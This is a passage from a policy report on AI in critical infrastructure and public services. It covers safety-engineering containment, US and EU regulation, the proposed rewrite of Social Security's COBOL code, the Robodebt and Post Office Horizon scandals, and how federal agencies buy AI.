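Crises make the difficulty worse. Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions of its training. On a power grid, for example, one line may fail and push its load onto a second, which overheats and fails too. Each failure takes the grid further from the normal conditions that make up most of the training data, so the model's advice probably becomes less reliable just as operators need it most. Experienced operators may never have seen such an event either, but they can reason from the physics of the equipment.

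AI may still be safe in some of these jobs, and a model may well make fewer mistakes than the program or person it replaces. But its owner cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that safety engineers expect, so a regulator would have to take the owner's word that the rates are that low.

### How engineers contain a model

Engineers usually design the plant so that nobody's life depends on the model. A steam turbine, for example, can break apart if it spins too fast. An AI controller may adjust the turbine's speed to save fuel, but a separate overspeed trip, with its own sensor, shuts off the steam if the speed passes a fixed limit.

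Suppose the AI drives the turbine towards a dangerous speed once a year, and the trip fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The two failures would coincide about once in 1,000 years, or once in 9 million hours, which nearly meets the limit for SIL 3. The owner needs only three faultless years to show that the AI errs no more than once a year, by the rule of three. About 3,000 successful tests would support the figure for the trip, and engineers can run those on a simple device without waiting for real emergencies. The owner can therefore make a good case that the whole arrangement is safe, even though they could never have proved this for the model alone.

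This calculation assumes that the AI and the trip fail independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, or if the AI can change the trip's limit over the network, a single fault may cause both to fail. A manager may also bypass the trip because it keeps stopping production. CISA lists bypassing safety processes among the main risks of adding AI to these plants. An inspector should therefore ask to see the wiring and the bypass records as well as the model's test results.

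An independent shutdown also works only if the system has a safe state to go into. Stopping the turbine protects the people near it, though the grid loses its electricity. A controller cannot stop an aircraft mid-flight, and cutting off the water to a hospital creates a new emergency. A shutdown would not have helped the power company either, because no machine was doing anything dangerous until the evening the electricity ran short.

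Limiting the model's authority helps with more of these cases. A water company might let AI adjust the chlorine in its supply between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre, while a simple controller rejects any figure outside that range. The model can still choose badly, but only within limits that the company's chemists consider safe. If polluted river water calls for a dose above that range, a person decides. Sharma and Pursiainen call this "bounded autonomy" and match four modes of oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of the consequences. Those criteria are sensible, but a whole sector may be too broad a unit to apply them to, since the same water company may use one AI system to answer questions about bills and another to set its chlorine dose.

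Manual fallback is the oldest precaution, and AI gradually weakens it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. It advises operators to keep training staff and to have them check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. This costs money every year, and the benefit may never be visible. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course.

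Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply established methods for managing risky technology now, before AI is so deeply embedded that problems become too difficult or expensive to fix. They also think the current wave of investment is large enough to cover the cost. Their argument for acting early is persuasive for physical design, since it is much cheaper to include a manual valve in a new plant than to add one later. It is weaker for detailed rules about models, because rules that suit the models of 2026 may not suit those of 2030.

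### What US agencies can require

The federal government has mostly offered advice. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, published a framework that suggests responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and public bodies. Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes it as a set of recommendations. The joint guidance of December 2025 is also voluntary. An operator that ignores either document breaks no AI rule, though it may look careless after an accident.

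The 2025 guidance is more useful than its status suggests. CISA tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to agree with each supplier on who is responsible for what. It also advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. To show how an operator might weigh a purchase, CISA describes a fictional organisation that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. The main risk CISA names is that staff would replace good equipment too early. Operators should worry at least as much that a generator will fail without any warning from the model.

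Older laws still apply whatever software a company uses. A water company that exceeds a legal limit on a contaminant breaks the law whether a chemist or a model set the dose, and regulators can penalise a power company that doesn't keep enough generation in reserve. But a regulator who watches only results learns that a model is bad only after it has done harm, and failures that happen once in 20 years may give no warning.

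Washington did once try to look ahead. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks within 90 days and every year after that. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering all 16 official sectors and elections, which are a subsector. GAO checked whether each one included six steps that it considered basic:

| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
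|---|---|---|---|
| Described the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Listed uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Listed protective measures | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies could describe what AI was doing and list sensible precautions, such as backup systems and kill switches, but they did not work out which dangers most needed them. GAO defines the level of risk by how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and all but one of the assessments left out likelihood. Without an estimate of likelihood, an official cannot tell whether to spend money on a common fault that delays a few trains or on a rare one that could flood a valley.

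The agencies had reasonable excuses. Ninety days is very short, the homeland security department's template did not include likelihood, and CISA officials pointed out that there was little historical data. The lack of data is a serious problem because, by the rule of three, a sector with few recorded hours cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate. Even so, an agency could have given a range, or said that the rate might be as high as one failure a year.

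CISA improved the template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not adequately address likelihood and recommended a further revision. The department agreed and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the requirement for yearly assessments. In March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy, during which the department paused work on National Security Memorandum 22, the 2024 directive that sets out which agency is responsible for each sector. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open and reported that the department had moved its estimated completion date to 31 March 2027, two years later than it had promised.

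### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Critical infrastructure is one of eight sensitive areas the Act lists for such systems, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. In that area, the Act covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must monitor it in use. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

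These duties have not started. They were originally due to apply to the listed areas from 2 August 2026, and to safety components in products such as machinery a year later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. European lawmakers have since moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the law firm VdA reports. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Utilities that buy before December 2027 may therefore run unchecked models for many years.

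The delay is defensible, because a company cannot easily comply with a duty to make its system accurate enough until there is an agreed way to measure accuracy, and vague rules might only produce a lot of paperwork. However, operators will keep buying AI while they wait.

The Act also excludes much of what operators use. A pressure monitor that protects a water main is probably a safety component, but a forecast of electricity demand probably isn't, even if the control room cannot work without it. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and some activities that a person reviews. The power company's vendor could have argued that its tool only advised the staff, and its contract would have supported this. Because the Act regulates AI according to its intended purpose, it may miss a tool that gradually becomes infrastructure without ever having a dangerous stated purpose.

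### Small operators and shared models

A large electricity company can hire statisticians to test a forecasting model on its own data from cold evenings, but a town water system with three employees can't, and probably nobody there has time to read the international guidance. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from the Georgetown research group CSET, identifies this gap in resources between large and small operators as a problem. Small operators also have good reason to want AI, because a tool that monitors the pumps overnight is worth more to a company with no night staff.

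Most British operators of essential services buy their AI rather than build it, according to techUK, which suggests that suppliers could use the same safety evidence for many customers. This would save small operators a lot of money. But the evidence would cover only the model, so someone would still have to test it on site with, for example, a town's old pumps and badly calibrated sensors.

One small plant could never collect enough operating hours to learn much about rare failures, but 1,000 plants using the same model could learn a good deal in a year if they pooled their records. The disadvantage of sharing a model is that all the plants may fail at the same time.

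Suppose that 200 power companies each use a different forecasting model, and that each model has a 1% chance of failing badly on a very cold evening, independently of the others. About two companies will be short of power on a typical cold evening, and they can probably buy it from their neighbours. The chance that ten or more fail at once is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose that all 200 use the same model, with a flaw that appears on 1% of cold evenings. The average number of failures per cold evening is still two, but on most of these evenings nothing goes wrong, and when the flaw appears, every company is short and none has power to sell. A regulator who inspected the companies one at a time would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

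In practice the companies would not behave so uniformly, since they would adapt a shared model with different data and some would keep other forecasts. The danger grows as those differences disappear. In a January 2024 paper, Pendleton and colleagues raised a similar concern about dependence on a handful of cloud companies, and they believe that several large outages have since proved them right. They also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator that relies on a distant data centre to help it recover from a blackout should therefore ensure that the same blackout cannot affect the data centre.

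Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* proposes stress tests to find out whether one component's failure would spread through the whole system. Banks already face similar tests, in which supervisors ask how they would cope with a crash. For AI, a supervisor could ask 50 utilities to spend a day without a particular model, or to work out what they would do if it gave them all the same wrong answer. The supervisor would first need a list of the utilities that use the model, which neither the American nor the British government seems to have.

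Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group defines the sector to include the makers of advanced models, data centres and specialised hardware, and wants CISA to lead on its security. Designation would give the sector access to federal resources and a recognised lead agency, though the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy and might resist. A lead agency could help with data centres, for example. They have no designation of their own, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing the new risks they create, as American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains.

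SC Media's opinion column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports the designation but raises the concern that companies would treat the resulting requirements as the most they need to do. A larger problem is that the proposal mainly concerns protecting AI companies from attack, and a well-defended data centre can still give a water company a bad forecast. A new sector would also come under National Security Memorandum 22, which the administration put on hold in 2025. All 17 assessments that GAO reviewed covered parts of the economy that already had a designation and a lead agency, but none evaluated the level of risk from AI.

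## What is lost when a working system is replaced all at once?

The power company in the earlier example could at first compare its AI tool with the older forecast. Wholesale replacement means retiring a working system or process all at once and putting AI or AI-written software in its place, so there is no period when the two can be compared. The new owners often learn what the old system did only when something it used to do stops happening.

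The best-known recent proposal of this kind concerned the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits. The SSA's *FY27 President's Budget Overview* reports 76.5 million recipients in fiscal 2025 and estimates 78.4 million recipients and about $1.7 trillion in payments for 2026.

### The plan to rewrite Social Security's code

In March 2025, Kelly's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to move all of the Social Security Administration's (SSA's) systems off COBOL within a few months. COBOL is a programming language from the late 1950s that many banks and governments still use. SSA's COBOL programs issue Social Security numbers, manage payments and calculate what each person receives. Kelly's sources, who had no permission to speak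 to the press, thought DOGE could meet its deadline only if generative AI translated most of the code into a newer language such as Java.

News stories usually put the size of the job at more than 60 million lines of code. The SSA Office of the Inspector General gave that count as of June 2010, and the present total may be quite different.

In April, Bloomberg reported a slower plan, under which SSA expected the work to take three years and cost about $1 billion. The story, which Insurance Journal carried, relied on one unnamed person. In the same month Gerald Connolly, a Democratic congressman, said a whistleblower had told him that SSA meant to replace critical systems in weeks or months without adequate planning. SSA answered neither news organisation, so it isn't clear whether the slower plan replaced the faster one or whether officials disagreed.

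By late 2026 neither plan had got rid of the COBOL. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) invited bids for a new support contract that September, it was still running mainframe applications in COBOL, Assembler and FORTRAN, according to ExecutiveBiz's *SSA Issues IT Support Services Recompete Solicitation*. Its strategy still calls for retiring old code, but it seems to be spending its money on other things. SSA itemised $2.1 billion of technology spending for fiscal 2026, and none of the named items is for replacing the COBOL core. The closest are $61 million for a single system in which staff take in and process claims, and $30 million for a "modern data layer" that would give every application the same version of the data. A three-year, $1 billion project would need about $330 million a year. Broader headings, such as $133 million for "other product development", could include some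 of the work.

SSA therefore seems to have modernised the systems around the core and left the core in place. The collapse that Kelly's sources feared did not happen, but SSA did not make the switchover either. The episode is therefore evidence about how officials planned, but not about how well AI-written code would have paid pensions.

SSA has meanwhile improved much of the service the public sees. It answered calls to its national number in 5.6 minutes on average in fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and ended 29 hours of weekly website downtime, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026). These are the agency's own figures, and some of the improvement came from moving over 2,000 employees from other work to the phones. Still, the figures weaken the argument that better service has to wait for a new core system.

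Waiting for a replacement also does some harm. The Social Security Administration explains in its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* that it will build some recommendations from auditors into its new systems over several years instead of fixing the old ones. If the new systems are late, the faults that the auditors found will last longer.

### What the old code contains

Benefits software begins as a translation of the law, and programmers then add to it for decades. Suppose a court ordered SSA in 1987 to recalculate the benefits of certain railway widows, and a programmer added 12 lines of code to do it. The programmer has since retired, the memo explaining the lines is in a box somewhere, and 4,000 women still depend on those lines. Someone reading the code today would find an unexplained exception and might well remove it as a mistake.

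Other rules are known to staff but not written in the code. In February 2025 Musk claimed that SSA's data showed 150-year-olds receiving benefits, which was not happening. Kelly's explanation is that the old programs probably stored certain dates relative to a reference date in 1875. Some COBOL programmers doubt this because the language has no standard reference date. Whatever the cause, Musk had the records but lacked the knowledge of the people who worked with them every day.

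A replacement system can get even simple arithmetic wrong. Federal law rounds a monthly retirement benefit down to the whole dollar, so someone whose calculation comes to $1,843.97 receives $1,843. If a new program rounded to the nearest dollar, it would overpay about half of some 70 million people by a dollar each, or roughly $35 million a month, and hardly anyone complains about an extra dollar. A careful programmer can look up the rounding rule in the statute, but the widows' rule may survive only in the code.

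People who know such things are becoming scarcer. Federal News Network's *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026) reported that SSA cut 7,000 employees in 2025 and now has about 50,000, its lowest number in decades. Most of them were probably not programmers, but the system also depends on claims clerks who know which cases the computer always gets wrong. SSA's front-line staff reportedly use a chatbot every day that finds and links to the relevant policy document, but it can help them only with rules that somebody wrote down.

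SSA's records of its systems were poor even before DOGE arrived. In *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024), an audit for the SSA Office of the Inspector General, Ernst & Young found that the agency had no approved strategy for replacing its old systems and no adequate way to identify and track them. The agency also had not kept planning and cost records for some of the projects the auditors sampled. An agency can't ensure that a replacement preserves everything its old systems do unless it first knows what those systems are.

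Replacement can also destroy the audit trail. When a disabled man appeals in 2027 against a 2019 benefits decision, a judge may need to see which rule the software applied and what data it used. If the agency moved only the current balances to the new system and scrapped the old one, it can tell the judge what it paid the man but not why.

Returning to the old system also soon becomes difficult. On the first day after a switchover, SSA could go back and lose a day's work. But the old data go out of date as people report deaths, marriages and new bank accounts only to the new system. After a few months, the agency would have to convert everything back, perhaps without the staff who ran the old programs, and it couldn't stop the new system before finishing the conversion without also stopping payments.

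### Three ways to change over

In a single switchover, the old system stops on Friday and the new one starts on Monday. Managers like this because they pay for only one system at a time and need no temporary software to connect the two. Sometimes they have no choice, since two controllers cannot both steer one machine. The disadvantage is that every remaining mistake takes effect at once.

Replacing a system gradually limits the damage from any one failure. An agency might first replace the program that prints letters, then the one that records changes of address, and leave the payment calculation until last. If the new letter program fails, people still get their money. But the old and new parts have to exchange data until the replacement is finished, and engineers must build those connections, maintain them for years and then throw them away.

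Gradual projects also tend not to finish. In 2017 SSA began a five-year plan to replace its core systems, then changed course in 2020 when the pandemic made online services more urgent. GAO had found that the plan for one of the systems lacked milestones for the whole effort and did not cover what would happen to the old components. Unless someone is responsible for switching off the old parts, the agency can end up maintaining both the old and the new. SSA official Sean Brune told Federal News Network that gradually adding functions to the old code had also built up "technical debt", the future work that each shortcut creates. Besides the main retirement and disability programs, the agency then had about 128 supporting applications, most of them written in COBOL.

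The third method is to run the old and new systems side by side. Both receive the same inputs, but only the old system's output is used. Staff investigate every difference and hand over control to the new system when they can explain all of them. An agency can combine this with gradual replacement and compare one part at a time.

Replacing a critical system in stages can take a long time, as it did in American air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to replace the main computers at its 20 high-altitude control centres by the end of 2010. It began with Salt Lake City and Seattle, where controllers found serious faults in the new software, including flight data attached to the wrong aircraft. The centres could fall back on the old computers while engineers made repairs. The agency finished in March 2015, more than four years late, after adding $330 million to a budget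 of about $2.1 billion. If it had switched every centre at once, all 20 would have faced those faults at the same time while directing aircraft.

Leaving old systems alone also carries risks. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. Nextgov's *Legacy government systems enter the AI era* (2025), a commentary, warns that the risk of a catastrophic failure grows with each year of delay. MS NOW's *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration*, an opinion column, takes the opposing view, pointing out that COBOL received an updated standard in 2023 and handles large volumes of business data very well. It recommends continuous modernisation, which need not mean abandoning COBOL.

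The two sides disagree less than it seems. A system with known security holes needs work whatever language it is written in, and a shortage of COBOL programmers is a good reason to start replacing COBOL early. But neither problem is a reason to replace a system in a few months. An urgent deadline mostly reduces the time for comparing the new system with the old one, which is how engineers find the mistakes.

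### If 99.9% of payments are right

Suppose SSA had switched to new code that got 99.9% of its 70 million monthly payments right. It would have made 70,000 wrong payments a month until someone found the fault. An ordinary test could easily miss it. If a tester checked 3,000 random payments and found all of them correct, she could conclude from the rule of three only that the error rate was below about 0.1%.

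The errors would also be unevenly distributed, because a program that applies a rule incorrectly does so for everyone the rule covers. So 99.9% accuracy could mean that nearly everybody gets the right amount every month, but one group of 70,000 people, say widows who also have a foreign pension, always gets the wrong amount.

Who would notice depends on the kind of mistake:

| What goes wrong | Who probably notices |
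|---|---|
| A payment is hundreds of dollars too low | The recipient, within days |
| A payment is a few dollars too low | Almost nobody |
| A payment is too high | SSA, perhaps years later, when it asks for the money back |
| The program never starts paying someone newly entitled | Possibly nobody |

An SSA technologist told Kelly that people inside the agency were worried about the last kind. A widow who doesn't know she qualifies has no reason to call about money she never received.

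Beneficiaries who notice a wrong payment have to reach someone at the Social Security Administration (SSA). The agency has about one field-office employee for every 4,000 beneficiaries, so each employee would have about four of the wrong payments to sort out every month on top of normal work. Callers may wait longer than the official average. The agency's inspector general found that in fiscal 2025, callers who accepted a callback waited over 100 minutes on average to speak to an agent. SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, replied that the agency measures waiting times as the rest of the industry does.

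If SSA ran the two systems side by side, it would calculate each month's payments twice and have a computer list the 70,000 that differed before any money went out. It would not depend on anyone calling to report a mistake. Staff could sort the list and might find that 60,000 of the differences involve people who have moved abroad, which would point to a single faulty rule. They might also find 400 cases with a normal payment in the old system and none in the new one, and a sensible manager would start with those.

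Comparing the two systems' results shows when they disagree but not which is right, and the old system will sometimes be wrong. If the new code copies an old mistake, the results will match and the comparison won't reveal it. A run from March to June would also miss the annual increase for inflation, which takes effect around the turn of the year, so SSA would probably need to run both systems for at least a full year. That is hard to fit into a plan of a few months and takes up a large part of a three-year plan.

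### What AI has changed

AI has made translating old code much cheaper since the plan of March 2025. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in late 2024 that modernising a large financial institution's transaction system would have cost more than $100 million three years earlier and now cost well under half that. McKinsey sells its own AI tool for such work, so the estimate may be generous. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports substantial gains in OpenAI's latest results for COBOL and other rare languages, but adds that the real test is whether the new program keeps the business rules and the exact arithmetic.

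In IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition*, Paul Holland, the technology chief of the migration company Astadia, described the usual way to rewrite an old program with AI. An AI model reads the program and writes a specification of what it does, and then a coding assistant writes a new Java program from the specification. Programmers don't usually ask the AI to translate the code line by line.

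Writing the new program from a specification produces cleaner code, but it makes the specification a single point of failure. If the model leaves the 12 lines about railway widows out of the specification, the new program will lack them too. If the team also generates its tests from the specification, the new program will still pass them all. Only a test against the old program's output would expose the omission.

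Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends tests of that sort and advises customers against a single switchover, even though it has a commercial interest in advertising speed. In February 2026 it said that its coding tool could do work that had taken consultants years, and shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of the world's COBOL, fell sharply. According to TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work*, Anthropic's method uses AI to map how the parts of a system depend on one another, while engineers replace one module at a time. Tests check that each new module's output is identical to the old one's, and the old and new code run together during the transition.

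An agency that lets its COBOL programmers go because AI can now translate COBOL loses the people best able to check the translation. Asa Kalavade, who runs a competing migration product at Amazon, asked in ITPro's *‘You need those experts to even define what these transformations are’* how anyone could validate the code without COBOL experts, and noted that such experts are becoming fewer.

AI-written software is at least easier to check than an AI agent that handles claims directly. Once a model has written a payment program in Java, the program gives the same answer to the same input every time, and engineers can read and test it like any other. Brian Peltier, SSA's chief AI officer, said in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* that AI agents are "nondeterministic" and need constant testing, including checks on samples of their work after release.

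### The Bun port

The best evidence for a fast rewrite comes from outside government. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner reported that he had used AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days. Bun, which he created, is a program that software developers use to run JavaScript code. Sumner is not a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and bought Bun in December 2025. But Bun's code is open, so anyone can download and try it.

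He was getting through nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read, let alone check, so the claim rests on automatic tests. Bun is unusually well suited to these. Its developers had already written a large collection of tests, mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, that run Bun from the outside and check its output. These tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they work on both the old version and the new one. Bun also imitates an older program, Node.js, whose public tests can be used to settle many arguments about what the right answer is.

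SSA has 60 million lines of code, about 112 times as many as Sumner ported. At his pace, translating them would take 1,232 days, or nearly three and a half years, which is close to the slower of the two reported plans. An agency could run many copies of an AI model at once, so this figure isn't a forecast. Translation is no longer the slow part, and it matters more whether SSA could check the result as Sumner could.

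SSA is better off in one respect, because it could test a new program on decades of real cases and the payments that followed, far more examples than any programmer would write by hand. But many of those payments include manual corrections by clerks, some rest on laws that have since changed, and some were wrong. Kelly's source at SSA said the team would have to develop tests to match the new system's output to the old, and thought that even several years would be too short to resolve every unusual case. SSA also has no equivalent of Node.js, because no other organization calculates American pensions.

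The consequences of a missed error also differ. A developer who finds a fault in the new Bun usually sees a crash or a wrong result, complains in public and goes back to last month's version, but a pensioner affected by an error in Social Security's new system can't switch back to the old one. Sumner's result makes it much more plausible that AI could translate SSA's code well within three years, but it doesn't make it any safer to switch over without a long parallel run.

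### When the person affected has to prove the error

Two earlier scandals, neither involving AI, show how much more harm a faulty system does when officials trust its figures and leave everyone else to disprove them.

Australia's government ran the scheme now known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between the income a person reported and the tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, software spread the income in those records evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt unless the person could supply better evidence.

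Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight of her claim. To clear herself, she might need payslips from several years earlier, and the employer may have closed since then.

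The software averaged incomes as officials intended, but they had replaced a human inquiry with a calculation that had no lawful basis. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel". Officials could have learned early on, and cheaply, how bad the averages were by comparing them with the real payslips staff had already obtained in old cases.

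In 1999 the British Post Office began replacing the paper accounts in its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, could check a paper ledger line by line when the cash didn't balance. Horizon showed them a shortfall, but they often couldn't see the data behind it, and Fujitsu's staff could alter branch records remotely. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as debts under the sub-postmasters' contracts and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

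The law made a defence harder because, from 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. To rebut this, a sub-postmaster needed records of the system's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Each defendant was also alone, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had reported such problems. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

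By then some had gone to prison. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result. In 2024, Parliament had passed a law quashing hundreds of the convictions, because the courts would have needed years to hear the appeals one at a time.

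## How does AI get through purchasing and audit without being examined?

The people caught up in Robodebt and the Horizon scandal had to find faults that officials could have looked for before trusting the software. American civilian agencies have rules that should ensure someone checks software first. On 3 April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget sent agencies two memoranda. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets rules for using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, sets rules for buying it. Neither covers AI that forms part of a national-security system.

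Suppose a federal agency is responsible for 10,000 small dams but can inspect only 1,000 a year. It already pays for software that stores inspection records and photographs. The vendor adds, at no extra charge, an AI feature that ranks the dams by how urgently they need repair, and the scheduling office starts sending inspectors to the top 1,000. Officials should examine the feature when they define the need, sign the contract, test it, authorise it, list it and monitor it, and auditors may review it later. The ranking could still go unexamined at every stage, even if nobody hides anything.

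### A feature that nobody asked for

In M-25-22, OMB expects a purchase to begin with a need. The agency brings together people who understand purchasing, security, privacy, law and other relevant fields. They list the risks and foreseeable uses, and make an initial judgement of whether any use is likely to be high-impact, which helps them decide what to ask vendors. OMB calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety.

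The dam agency never held that meeting, because nobody there decided to buy anything. In its April 2026 audit of AI purchases, GAO calls this a vendor-driven approach. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, bought software to track building and equipment maintenance. The vendor offered a customer-support chatbot as an extra, although GSA had stated no requirement for one. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also ordered medical software that came with AI capabilities.

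According to GAO, agencies can get new capabilities sooner this way. But they may have no contract terms about AI, which makes unexpected costs or "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability, more likely. They also have no written standard for judging the tool. GSA, for example, never wrote a specification to judge its chatbot against. That hardly matters if the chatbot explains how to report a broken boiler, but an agency would get the dam ranking the same way, and a wrong answer there could leave a failing dam uninspected for years.

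The purchasing rules do not cover AI inside a common commercial product such as a word processor. To decide whether a product is exempt, officials consider whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes besides AI. The dam software is specialised, so the rules should cover it. An ordinary office suite with a built-in AI assistant is harder to classify. OMB thinks that a word processor probably falls under the rules if staff use it mainly for its AI, but a purchasing officer signing the contract cannot know how they will use it. In 2024, after reviewing how the FBI was adopting AI, the Justice Department's inspector general also reported that commercial products could contain AI that the bureau did not know about.

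The purchasing rules in M-25-22 also miss some older contracts. They apply to contracts that agencies first put out to bid on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies extend after that date. If the dam agency signed a five-year contract in 2024 with no yearly renewals, the ranking could run until 2029 before those rules applied. The rules on use in M-25-21 cover existing AI as well, but they help only if somebody notices that the AI is there.

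Contractors also use AI on their own initiative. An engineering firm that inspects dams for the agency might write its reports with a chatbot. OMB does not regulate this incidental use, but it warns agencies of the risk and tells them to consider when to require contractors to disclose their AI use.

### What the contract leaves out

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth at the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments and GSA, and read 44 contracts and agreements behind them. It chose the 13 for variety, so they can't show how common any problem is. The agencies signed all 44 contracts and agreements between September 2018 and February 2025, before OMB issued its memorandum M-25-22. OMB later tried to solve the problems they illustrate, so those problems shouldn't be counted as failures to follow the memorandum.

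Two cases come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its staff wanted generative AI to help local communities draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce the damage from future disasters. Waiting for a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to run the tests they wanted after the award to improve the planning features.

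In the other case, FEMA used AI to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs. It did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, and officials told GAO that they therefore could not share the model's results with other federal agencies and the states. This slows disaster recovery, because a state needs to know which streets to send help to. It probably also removes an easy check on the model, since state officials with crews on those streets could have reported its errors.

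In February 2026 homeland security officials told GAO that FEMA had retired both tools. GAO did not attribute either retirement to these contract problems.

M-25-22 addresses both kinds of omission. OMB requires contracts to state what the government and the vendor each own, and to permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also ensure they can keep using the components they need to operate and monitor a system. But these terms protect an agency only if the contract includes them, and two increasingly important ways of buying make that less certain.

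One route is the other transaction agreement, which is generally not subject to the federal purchasing regulation. An ordinary contract includes standard clauses, some of which let the government examine the contractor's costs. In an other transaction agreement, officials must choose which protections to include. Companies that rarely work for the government often prefer these agreements because they can negotiate over intellectual property, may get a decision sooner and don't need to set up special accounting systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies.

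GAO has found that other transaction agreements carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. The risk depends on who negotiates, because a well-informed official can write in stricter testing terms than a standard contract would contain, but a less experienced one may not realise that anything is missing. OMB expects more transparency in contracts for high-impact AI, so officials should be most careful when they use these agreements to buy it.

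Government-wide deals are the other route. GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to negotiate prices and terms once for all agencies. OMB then directed agencies to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, and in August GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One experienced team can negotiate better privacy and security terms than dozens of small agencies working alone. GSA's contract language for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, limits how vendors can use people's conversations.

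But GSA can't know what each agency will do with a general-purpose chatbot. One office may use it to tidy up emails and another to decide which dams look unsafe in photographs. Whether a use is high-impact depends on the decision it supports, so the ordering agency still has to make that judgement, though buyers may assume from the ease of ordering that somebody has already made it. The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts, because OMB's guidance on AI adds to the existing purchasing rules.

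### Why buyers find it hard

Officials at five agencies (the Commerce Department was the fifth) told GAO about difficulties that it sorted into six areas:

| Area | An example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | VA staff buying AI for benefits claims struggled to set criteria for comparing bids |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | Maven staff held a two-day meeting on the subject and still wanted more training |
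| Slow timetables and old kinds of contract | VA leaders said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | Maven's early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to weekly deliveries |
| Early and continuous testing | Government standards officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist |
| Price and overall cost | An Army programme received proposals of about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software |

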